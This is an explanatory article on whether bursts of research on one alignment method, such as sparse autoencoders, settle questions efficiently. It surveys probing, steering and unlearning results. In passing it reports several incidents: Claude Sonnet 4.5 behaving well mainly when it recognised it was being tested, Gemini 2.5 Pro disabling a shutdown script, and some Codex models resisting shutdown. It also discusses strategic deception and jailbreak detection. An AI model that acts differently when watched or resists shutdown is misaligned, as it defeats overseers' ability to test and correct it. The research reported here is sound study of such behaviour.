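# Do fast research waves settle AI alignment questions efficiently?

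## What is a research wave in AI alignment, and what would count as settling a question?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what the people who build and run them intend. Broader definitions also cover a system's goals and values. Scientists still know little about what goals or values today's systems have, if they have any, so much current work uses the narrower definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026): "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Some researchers train models to refuse harmful requests, some attack models to find out where they fail (red-teaming), and some try to explain what happens inside a neural network (interpretability). In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and found 2,182 on the safety of highly capable systems. These three activities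 made up 72% of those 2,182 papers.

Alignment research often comes in waves. A research wave is a rapid rise in the number of people working on one method or finding, followed by a fall or levelling off. A wave may be an efficient way to learn what a method can do, because many people try it at once, find its limits within a year or two, and move on. It may also be wasteful. Several teams may run the same experiments while other problems get less attention, and the field may end up dropping a good method or keeping a poor one.

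### Why topics come in waves

AI research as a whole moves in surges. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted topics in 80,814 papers from five large conferences between 2017 and 2025. The conferences published fewer than 340 papers on language models a year through 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, rose almost as abruptly. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, grew steadily over the same years, so surges are common but not inevitable. They are also hard to foresee. Khanbayov and Kurban tested a set of early-warning signs, and 27% of the topics flagged by those signs went on to surge, compared with 13.5% of topics in general.

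Those counts show rises but not falls. *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked both in 13,388 papers that users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had picked out as notable. The median topic took eight months to reach its largest share of papers and one month to lose half of that share. The one-month figure probably exaggerates how quickly topics fade, because a topic needed only 15 papers to qualify. Its best month might include only a handful, and two or three fewer the next month would halve that number.

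A topic's share of papers can also fall in a growing field without the topic shrinking. In Silva and Oduro's data, agent foundations, the most theoretical branch of alignment, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. But the total number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, so those percentages work out to about six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025. A wave depends on how many people are working on a topic, and both shares and paper counts are rough proxies for that number.

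Several things push researchers in the same direction at the same time. New models give them new things to study. Silva and Oduro link the growth of red-teaming and alignment training to the spread of chat models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team (2025) gives a similar reason for changing direction, since recent models show safety-relevant behaviour that earlier ones did not. Novelty also attracts attention. Du and colleagues found that the papers with the most unusual combinations of topics drew twice the median number of votes. People and money matter too. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, an undated essay by an interpretability researcher, attributes much of the excitement of 2024 to one enthusiastic mentor, Neel Nanda, and the many young researchers he was supervising. According to *The Story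 So Far*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, tens of millions of dollars went into interpretability after 2023. Both accounts are recollections, and neither measures how much a mentor or a grant contributed.

### The stages of a wave

A wave begins with a first result suggesting that a method can do something nobody could do before, often in a small or artificial setting. Interpretability had such a result in 2023. Researchers had looked for single neurons that stood for single concepts and had not found them. They then showed, in a deliberately simple model of 512 neurons, that combinations of neurons could match concepts such as "God". They found these combinations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary.

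People then rush to repeat the result on larger models, build variants of the tool and look for uses. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, describes the field growing from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, but that figure covers every method in this kind of interpretability, and so more than one wave.

Doubts grow when someone tries the method on a harder case or compares it with a simpler method. According to *The Story So Far*, by 2024 and 2025 strategies that had worked on simple models were failing on real ones, different teams were reporting different results for the same model, and attempts at practical uses such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. Some people have doubts from the beginning, but at this stage experiments start to support them. A commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recalls leaving interpretability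 out of a 2021 agenda of safety problems because of such early doubts.

The wave then ends in retreat or in absorption into ordinary practice. Retreat can be public, as when the DeepMind team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped pursuing the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. The same commenter thanked the team for writing down its reasons and added that "most people pivot quietly." In absorption, researchers keep using the method, but it stops being news. Retreat and absorption look much alike from a distance because fewer papers name the method in their titles either way. Interest can also return. *The Story So Far* describes interpretability as exciting again, with newer techniques, and the essay on the sparse autoencoder "bubble" calls the retreat an overcorrection.

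People worried about scientific fashions long before alignment research began. Claude Shannon founded information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy channels, in 1948, and within a few years people were applying it to psychology, economics and birdsong. In March 1956 he published a short note, "The Bandwagon", warning that the subject had been "sold, if not oversold" (quoted in Noll 2016, *Claude E. Shannon*). He feared that the boom could collapse overnight once people saw that a few exciting words did not solve all their problems, and he asked for fewer, better papers and slow experimental checking (Soni and Goodman 2017, *TMI*, a chapter of their biography of Shannon). The theory remained useful after the fashion passed, and Noll gives the example of the error-correcting codes that later made compact discs practical.

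### Probes, baselines and negative results

Much of the evidence about waves in interpretability comes from comparisons with a very simple tool, the linear probe. As a neural network processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on these numbers to detect one property, such as harmful intent. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products, and classifies the property as present if the total passes a threshold.

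*The Story So Far* gives a toy example with three neurons, whose activations average 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when a model processes text about cats. A probe uses those averages as weights to score new texts, and a higher score means a text is more likely to be about cats. A text that produces activations of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4 scores 0.70, while one that produces 0.1, 0.9 and 0 scores 0.08. The probe doesn't show how the model reasons about cats, and it may miss contexts that the researchers left out of their examples. However, it takes little compute and remains in everyday use.

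A baseline is a simple existing method against which researchers compare a new one. Without that comparison, they learn little from the new method's results. In interpretability, the baseline is often a linear probe, or just asking the model a question. The DeepMind team recommends starting with baselines and designing new methods only after the baselines have failed.

A negative result is a reported finding that a method did not do what researchers hoped, or did no better than a simpler one. For example, a gardener might put an expensive fertiliser on half her tomatoes, pick the same weight from both halves and tell her neighbours. If she didn't tell them, they would keep buying the fertiliser.

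### Four questions a wave might settle

To settle a question is to produce evidence strong enough that informed researchers who disagreed before would now agree on the answer. A field can lose interest in a method without ever meeting that standard. How hard the standard is to meet depends on which of four questions people are asking:

- Is the reported effect real?
- Does the method beat simpler ones on a particular task?
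- Could the approach work in principle?
- Will it work on future, more capable systems?

The easiest question to settle is usually whether an effect is real, because the model, the test and the reported number already exist. Another team can repeat the experiment, change one thing and see whether the number holds. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case in which the AI company Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. The subtraction only partly worked, so the 8% figure doesn't settle how the model behaves, but it was enough to show that the 0%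 depended partly on the model recognising the tests.

A comparison with simpler methods requires more, because the two sides have to agree on a task and someone has to give the baseline a fair try. The DeepMind team had predicted that a probe built on a sparse autoencoder would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. That is a clear negative result for the tasks the team tried, though someone who believes in the method can still propose a different task, and will sometimes be right to.

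When the question is whether an approach could work in principle, one convincing success is enough to show that it can, but failures count for much less. A failure is evidence against the version that people tried, with the data, computing power and ideas they had. Only a proof that no version could succeed would establish that the approach cannot work. The DeepMind team gave up on complete reverse-engineering but still wrote that it could not rule out success with more time and investment. In the essay on the sparse autoencoder bubble, the author concedes that the tool did not help in his own research but argues that better engineering, or a better theory of how models represent concepts, might yet make it work.

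Questions about future systems are the hardest to settle because nobody can run the experiment. Researchers instead use proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal they cannot yet test directly. The DeepMind team strongly recommends proxy tasks but warns that they can mislead. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. That detector would do very well on a benchmark but fail against a model that deceives strategically. A proxy that used to work can also fail as models become more capable, as happened when Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned to recognise Anthropic's tests.

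Some people reject any inference from present models to future ones. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *psa almost nobody is working on alignment* thinks that many users there see alignment work on current products as unrelated to aligning superhuman AI, though the commenter does not share that view. No result on a present-day model could settle the question for people who hold it. Their objection is part of a wider disagreement about what would count as success in alignment.

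### Three measures of efficiency

Efficiency in settling a question has three measures: calendar time, researcher time and the rate of wrong verdicts. Calendar time runs from the first result to the evidence that settles the question. Researcher time is the total work done in that period, including parallel work by several teams. The rate of wrong verdicts is the share of conclusions that are false, through either false abandonment or false adoption. False abandonment means dropping a method that would have worked with more effort, better tools or larger models. False adoption means taking up or keeping a method that does not do what its users believe.

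A wave can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose that 100 researchers settle in six months what five researchers would have settled in six years. The wave uses 50 researcher-years and the small group 30, so the wave takes two-thirds more labour but delivers the answer five and a half years sooner. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how urgent the answer is. The DeepMind team takes seriously the possibility of AI with broadly human-level abilities within two to five years, and particularly values work that would be useful in that time. Someone who expects such AI to take decades would have less reason to accept the extra labour. Adding researchers also saves less time on questions about future systems, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

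Wrong verdicts are the hardest of the three to count. People who adopt a poor method keep using it and have many chances to notice the mistake, but when a field drops a good method, few people remain who might find out. Any tally of known errors therefore probably understates false abandonment. The tally also depends on what the verdict was about. Suppose a team finds that a method does no better than a linear probe on three tasks and turns to other work. The finding may be correct for those tasks, but whether the team was wrong to leave depends on what the method would have done with another year of effort, which the team can't learn from the three tasks.

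## Why might a concentrated burst of effort answer a question sooner?

A burst is the busiest part of a research wave, when many people work on the same method at once. The argument for bursts is that many tests run at the same time, shared tools reduce the work each test takes, rivals look for flaws, and an early negative result frees people for better work.

Running many tests at once helps because a method can fail for many reasons. It may not work on large models, it may lose to a linear probe, or the first result may have depended on a quirk of one dataset. A single team would check these possibilities one after another, while a dozen teams can check them all in the same month. They will also try the method in different ways. Suppose a method works, but any one team has only a 30% chance of getting it to work on a first attempt. One team's failure is then only weak evidence against the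 method. If ten teams try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, so ten failures would be strong evidence against it. They would be weaker evidence if the teams had copied each other's code or used the same small models, because all ten could then fail for the same reason.

Shared tools matter more as more people use them. A software library that takes twelve person-months to build and saves one person-month per project would lose nine person-months over three projects, but save a net 38 over fifty. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes the related point that whether a method counts as simple depends on the tools a team already has. Tracing a model's internal steps is a quick first check for a team that has already trained the tools for it, but a project in itself for a team that has to train them.

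### Doing the most informative thing first

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, made a more exact argument for early testing in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (2018). For a project with several parts that must all succeed, he recommends first doing whatever is most informative per unit of time. If researchers begin with the easy parts and a hard part then proves impossible, the earlier work is wasted. But the hardest part is not always the best place to start, because it may take days when a quicker check could have shown in an hour that the project would fail.

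His main example has a 30-minute task with a 90% chance of success and a four-hour task with a 40% chance. Assume first that nobody can tell whether a task has failed until it ends. Starting with the short task gives a 10% chance of saving four hours, which is worth 24 minutes on average. Starting with the long task gives a 60% chance of saving 30 minutes, which is worth 18 minutes. The short task should therefore come first.

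Failures often show up partway through, however. Steinhardt's other method assumes that a failure is equally likely to appear in every minute of work. If failures appear at a rate λ, the chance of working for a time T without meeting one is e^(−λT). That chance is the task's success probability, p, which gives the formula

rate = −ln(p) / T

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the short task, the rate is −ln(0.9)/0.5, or 0.21 failures per hour. For the long task it is −ln(0.4)/4, or 0.23, and Commoncog's *A Better Way To Allocate Your Career Time* gets the same two figures. Now the long task should come first, by a narrow margin. The order changes because the long task often fails early under this assumption, and so takes about 2.6 hours on average instead of four.

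In a clearer case, Steinhardt compares a familiar calculation that takes 12 hours and succeeds 90% of the time with an unfamiliar one that takes two hours and succeeds 65% of the time. The unfamiliar calculation has about 25 times the failure rate per hour, and both methods put it first.

By the same formula, if two people work on the short and long tasks at the same time, their rates add up to 0.44 failures per hour, almost twice the rate for one person. Per hour of labour, though, the rate is 0.22, slightly below the 0.23 that one person gets by starting with the long task. On these assumptions, a burst brings the answer forward but does not reduce the labour needed to reach it. Any saving in labour has to come from other sources, such as shared tools or work that other people can now skip.

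Steinhardt goes further and recommends a quick check of every part before completing any of them, which he calls de-risking. For example, someone who needs a large dataset can download and inspect a few thousand examples before setting up the rest. He also suggests replacing a difficult component with a version that cheats. A team designing a monitoring system around a lie detector could give the system the correct answers in place of the detector's output. If the system still fails, improving the detector won't fix it.

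The evidence that this approach works is weak. Steinhardt had made little progress for over a year before adopting it and then finished a project every four months on average, but he made other changes too. He also admits that he made up his probabilities and that nobody can estimate them so precisely in practice. The approach is most useful when the differences are large, as with the 12-hour calculation. It also needs a reliable way to recognise failure, since one failed attempt rules out only a small share of the possible versions of a method.

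### Why rivals help

A commenter under a forum post about *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* observes that even smart people avoid running the test that could show their own project won't work, often without realising it. Rivals have less reason to avoid that test, because they have not spent a year on the method and may be able to publish a paper showing that it fails.

An investigation by DeepMind's interpretability team shows the value of starting with a simple test and of having other groups work on the same question. The team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a list of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. Examining the internals of such a large model would have taken a lot of work, so the team first read the model's written reasoning. It suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing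 the shutdown came first. When the team changed the instructions to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted under the clarified instructions, so the explanation that held for Gemini may not hold for every model. The DeepMind team could not investigate further because the Codex models are closed to outsiders.

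### A two-week limit

The DeepMind team also puts a time limit on exploratory work. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working, and to drop it if it shows no promise. Researchers set the limit in advance and stop every few days to ask what they have found. When they reach the limit, they review their progress, ideally with someone from outside the project. If they still have no task on which to test their insight, they can extend the work once, again for a fixed period.

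The team aims for two weeks but expects the time to vary with the cost of experiments and the number of people involved. Designing a new type of neural network, for example, takes longer to produce useful feedback. Researchers can also drop one approach and spend another two weeks on a different approach to the same problem.

An obvious objection to a short time limit is that it would cut off long, undirected exploration, which may produce the most important discoveries. The team accepts that this might be true, and its members disagree about how much weight to give it. They reply that researchers already do plenty of curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it, and that more researchers persist too long than give up too early. A commenter on the essay was unconvinced and pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before inventing them.

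The essay describes a project that would have been difficult under a strict two-week limit. Researchers working with Jack Lindsey, who leads a team at Anthropic, began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" character played by a chat model is. They spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found a pattern in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to the character. This gave them ideas for practical tests, such as whether strengthening the pattern would make the model harder to manipulate. The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's group can work with looser limits because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models. That may be right, but the limit then depends on who is doing the work. A strict limit also favours methods that show promise quickly over methods that need months of building before anyone can test them.

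### How much an early "no" can save

A simple calculation shows when a burst pays for itself. Suppose that a method needs 40 more person-years of work and has a 70% chance of being doomed, which means that the work would produce nothing useful. A burst of 6 person-years would expose a doomed method 80% of the time, and researchers would then abandon it. The average saving is

0.7 × 0.8 × 40 − 6 = 16.4 person-years.

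The result depends on how doubtful the method is and how much work remains. With the other numbers unchanged, the burst would only break even if the method had about a 19% chance of being doomed, or if it needed only about 11 more person-years. Bursts therefore make most sense for methods that need much more work and that informed people already doubt.

A burst can also stop a good method by mistake. Let f be the chance of that happening when the method is good, and let V be the method's net value, measured in person-years after subtracting the cost of developing it. Since the method has a 30% chance of being good, the average loss is 0.3 × f × V, and the burst is worth

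16.4 − 0.3 × f × V.

If the burst causes researchers to wrongly abandon one good method in five (f = 0.2), it is no longer worthwhile once V reaches about 273 person-years. If they wrongly abandon half of them (f = 0.5), the limit falls to about 109. A method that prevented a serious accident with an AI system could easily be worth more than either figure. If it were worth 5,000 person-years, the burst would be worthwhile only if researchers wrongly abandoned fewer than about 1.1% of good methods. The loss is smaller if someone later revives the method, because the only losses are then the delay and the effort of starting again.

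So far, this is an argument for testing early, and it would apply equally to a slow test if everyone else waited for the result, but they rarely do. Suppose other researchers keep putting 10 person-years a year into the method during the test. Twelve testers need half a year to do their 6 person-years of work. By then the others have used 5 of the 40 person-years, leaving 35 to save, so the average saving is 0.7 × 0.8 × 35 − 6, or 13.6 person-years. Two testers would need three years, by which time only 10 person-years would remain, and their test would lose 0.4 person-years on average. Even if overlapping work doubled the effort in the twelve-person test to 12 person-years, it would still save 7.6 on average.

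These numbers are all invented, but some evidence from real laboratories suggests that exploration is useful. *Exploit or Explore?* examined how structural biology labs divide their resources and simulated what would have happened if they had not explored. Output and citations fell substantially in the simulations. This supports putting some resources into gathering information before committing to a project, although a lab that explores steadily is different from a whole field that rushes to one method.

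### When an answer has a deadline

Short AI timelines strengthen the case for speed. If powerful systems arrive before researchers know whether a safety method works, developers have to decide without the answer, which may be of little use afterwards. In the earlier comparison, 100 researchers settle a question in six months and five take six years. If such systems had a 20% chance of arriving in any given year, the six-month answer would have an 89% chance of coming in time and the six-year answer only 26%. With a yearly chance of 3%, the figures would be 98% and 83%, so the extra labour would improve the odds much less.

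A METR study of how far AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic led many people to shorten their timelines, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. However, the study was not a controlled experiment, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

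A deadline does not justify a burst on every question. When today's models offer only very poor tests of a future problem, the DeepMind team usually recommends waiting for better tests. One example is detecting deception in future models that might reason in lists of numbers instead of words. The team considers this extremely important but does not know enough about what such models will look like to study them productively. Slowing AI development would also extend the deadline. OpenAI's chief scientist has said he hopes the industry will slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

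The DeepMind team argues that even if human-level AI were 20 years away, researchers would make faster progress for the same effort by testing their ideas along the way. This argument supports frequent testing more than it supports large groups, since a small group can also test its ideas often.

### Cheaper tests with AI agents

AI agents, which can write code and run experiments on their own, are making it easier to test ideas. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, gives figures on the company's own researchers' use of agents. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended on the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026)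 reports estimated rates of 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices.

Doubling the success rate from 23% to 46% can more than double the time saved. A researcher might give an agent a test that would take her three hours, spend half an hour checking the result, and do the whole test herself if the agent has failed. With a 23% success rate, she would spend 2.8 hours on average and save about 6% of her time. At 46%, she would spend 2.1 hours and save about 29%, almost five times as much. Alignment researchers might do better or worse, because OpenAI measured only tasks that its staff chose to delegate. The company also cautioned that staff may have changed what they delegate, so some of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable tasks.

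Checking can take up much of the time that agents save. OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, it revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others after a sign error undermined an argument. A burst that produces many more results needs people or reliable automatic checks to catch such errors.

Reducing the labour needed for research does not necessarily strengthen the case for a burst, because it reduces the work of persisting with a method as well as the work of testing it. If agents cut all the labour in the earlier calculation by 30%, the burst would take 4.2 person-years and the remaining work 28, and the average saving would fall from 16.4 person-years to about 11.5. If the burst wrongly stopped one good method in five, it would no longer be worthwhile once a good method's net value reached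 about 191 person-years, instead of 273. Agents strengthen the case for bursts most when they reduce the labour of quick tests more than that of long development.

OpenAI's figures also don't show whether agents can judge which research direction deserves the effort. *You can't skip exploration* separates how many experiments researchers run from how well they choose them and how much they learn from each one. Completing more delegated tasks mainly increases the number of experiments. In an earlier report from September with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Researchers had also stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six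 months.

That division of labour may be changing. In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and said that the ideas they discussed for the model GPT-6 Astra had come from people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that the company's Codex agent had helped to generate key insights about training. In tests outside OpenAI, models still fall short. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on the work of staff at Epoch AI, a research group, including planning research projects, and the two best models met 65% of the criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models the following month, and none reached the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

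## What did the wave of work on sparse autoencoders settle?

The case for bursts has so far rested on invented numbers, but the wave of research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provides some real ones. The wave began in autumn 2023 and reached a turning point in March 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had put much of its effort into SAEs, announced that it would give SAE research lower priority. During those 17 months, researchers built many versions of SAEs and then compared them with simpler methods, mostly in the last six months.

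### How a sparse autoencoder works

At any given point in Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, the list of activations has 2,304 entries. Many entries respond to several unrelated concepts, so reading them one at a time explains little. A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the model represents more concepts than the list has entries by giving each concept its own direction, a fixed pattern across many entries. The patterns overlap, but they interfere little if only a few concepts are active at once.

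An SAE is a tool for finding those directions without anyone naming the concepts in advance. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the usual design. An encoder turns the list of activations, x, into a much longer list, z:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a table of learned weights, b_enc is a list of learned offsets, and f replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the original activations from z as closely as it can:

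x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z belongs to one item, called a latent, in the SAE's dictionary. The matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction. A typical dictionary has 32 times as many latents as x has entries, or 73,728 for Gemma-2-2B.

Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small, on average, over millions of examples:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the entries of z. A larger λ makes the SAE use fewer latents but reconstruct the activations less accurately.

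Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three units of the first direction plus four of the second rebuild x exactly, with a penalty of 7λ. Five units of the third also rebuild it exactly, with a penalty of 5λ, so training favours that solution. If (0.6, 0.8) is the model's pattern for legal language, the SAE has found a concept. But nothing in the loss refers to concepts, so the method works only if the lowest-penalty description of the activations is also the meaningful one.

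To learn what a latent stands for, researchers usually show a language model the passages that activate the latent most strongly and ask for a short description. They then calculate an automated interpretability score by testing whether a model can use the description to predict which other passages activate the latent.

### Hopes and variants, 2023 to 2024

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, presented one of the first results in September 2023. A team at Anthropic published its study of a model with 512 neurons on 4 October. Between them, the two papers reported latents for things such as DNA sequences and legal terms.

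The most ambitious hope was that SAEs would completely break down a model's activations into the concepts the model actually uses. Many people saw this as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes. A more modest hope was that SAEs would reveal things nobody had thought to look for.

In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do basic science on them. Other groups had similar aims. In 2024 Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained them on GPT-4. New designs also appeared quickly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) lists six from between 26 April and 31 July 2024, and another, Matryoshka, from that December. Of the six, TopK drops the sparsity penalty and keeps a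 fixed number of the largest entries in z, while JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. In August 2024, DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, so other researchers did not have to train their own.

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers could not check whether an SAE's dictionary was correct. They mostly judged new designs by how accurately each one reconstructed the model's activations with a given number of latents. Makelov, Lange and Nanda proposed better tests as early as May 2024, in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. But when Kantamneni and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2025, they found only three papers in which SAEs had helped with a realistic task, and two in which SAEs had not.

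### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind wanted a downstream task that people cared about and on which SAEs should have an advantage. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts that contain a jailbreak, a trick for getting a model to comply with a request it should refuse. An ordinary linear probe is dense, meaning that it uses every activation, so it can learn accidental quirks of its training data. The team reasoned that a probe using only a few meaningful latents should be less prone to this and therefore do better on unfamiliar prompts.

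The team trained its probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from a different distribution. For the training set, it combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another, and disguised some of the harmful requests with four jailbreaks. The test set came from other datasets and used two other jailbreaks. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for the key words in a dangerous question.

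Probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used a single latent did much worse and could not fit even the training data. With about 20 latents, SAE probes fitted the training data and handled new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected them to beat the dense probe. The team suspected that its SAEs had been trained on too few chat conversations, but further training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

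The detailed results are less negative than this summary. With five or more latents, most of the gap disappeared, and the best single latent from a retrained SAE sometimes came close to the dense probe. SAE probes were usable, but dense probes performed better and took much less compute.

Part of the loss came from the SAEs' imperfect reconstructions of the activations, which left out information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. When the team trained a dense probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals, its AUROC fell by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

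SAEs had also helped prepare the test. While inspecting latents, the team noticed that a latent for question marks separated the harmful examples from the harmless ones very well, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed such quirks before the final comparison. Otherwise, the dense probe might have learned them and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

Smith and colleagues wrote that the probing results alone would not have changed their plans. They lowered the priority of SAE research because other groups had found similar failures on other tasks, and the few successes were mostly in narrow or contrived settings. They also suspected that the field had over-invested in SAEs. They kept SAEs as a tool and said they might return to researching them if someone made progress on the main flaws.

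### A hundred datasets and better baselines

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest of those other studies. They collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows from another, and compared SAE probes with five standard methods on Gemma-2-9B. They imagined a practitioner who tries every available method and uses whichever does best on validation data. If SAE probes are useful, adding them to her options should improve her results on new data.

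With plenty of clean data, a practitioner who had the option of using SAE probes would have picked one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and her average performance would have dropped slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder by giving the probes as few as two training examples, making one class rare, or mislabelling up to half the data. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve performance at any level of difficulty. On eight tasks with test data that differed from the training data, they often did worse than an ordinary linear probe. One latent that recognised the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation into French.

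Several early results had looked better for SAE probes. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the study's two lead authors, describes promising results that misled them and then vanished once they worked harder on the baseline. It adds that they "really wanted SAEs to win". The clearest case concerns which part of the prompt the probe uses. Anthropic had reported in October 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on one dataset when they used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, not just its value at the end. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baseline still used only the end of the prompt. When they added a baseline that could also use the whole prompt, the SAE share fell to 8.7%.

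Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs, from the original to Matryoshka. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. The engineering work of 2024 had produced SAEs that reconstructed activations more accurately, but this brought little or no benefit in probing.

### Steering and unlearning

Researchers also hoped to use SAEs for steering, which means pushing a model's output towards a concept by strengthening the matching direction in its activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) tested steering with 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma models. A language model gave each steered answer three marks from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. A low mark on any of the three sharply reduced the overall score.

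Telling the model in the prompt to include the concept scored 0.894 on average. LoRA, a form of extra training that takes little compute, scored 0.615. Difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, scored 0.239. SAEs scored 0.165, higher than directions taken from linear probes, which scored 0.098.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether each method could detect the concepts. SAEs had an AUROC of 0.695, well below the 0.940 of linear probes. But they had chosen each SAE latent by its automatic description, and these descriptions are often shallow or wrong. When they used labelled examples to choose the latent instead, the SAE score rose to 0.917, so the SAEs did contain fairly good detectors that the first method had missed. Choosing latents this way did not help with steering, where the score fell slightly to 0.157.

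Unlearning means removing dangerous knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. Farrell, Lau and Conmy published the first of these tests in October 2024, in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, using multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons. To be sure the model knew an answer, they kept only questions it got right in all 24 orderings of the options. They then forced a latent's value below zero whenever it became active. In one example, setting a latent for evolution and adaptation to about −20 made the model switch to a wrong answer, with little effect on other text. Setting it to zero had no noticeable effect.

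To remove more knowledge, Farrell and colleagues had to change 10 or more latents at once, and the side effects grew. They compared the method with RMU, an existing technique that retrains the model's weights. For a similar amount of unlearning, the SAE method damaged answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography more than RMU did, though it seemed to disturb the model's predictions on ordinary web text less. They concluded that SAEs or the ways of using them would have to improve before the method could compete.

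### Comparisons with random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (January 2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues used a different kind of test to check whether SAEs find anything that a model has learned. They trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. In many settings, the SAEs' latents still earned interpretability scores close to those from trained models. This is likely because text has structure of its own. Even a random network gives the same word the same starting pattern, so an SAE can find a latent for that word.

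However, latents from random models tended to respond to one or a few specific words at every layer, while those from trained models became less tied to particular words in later layers. SAEs had therefore picked up something the trained models had learned, but the usual scores did not show it.

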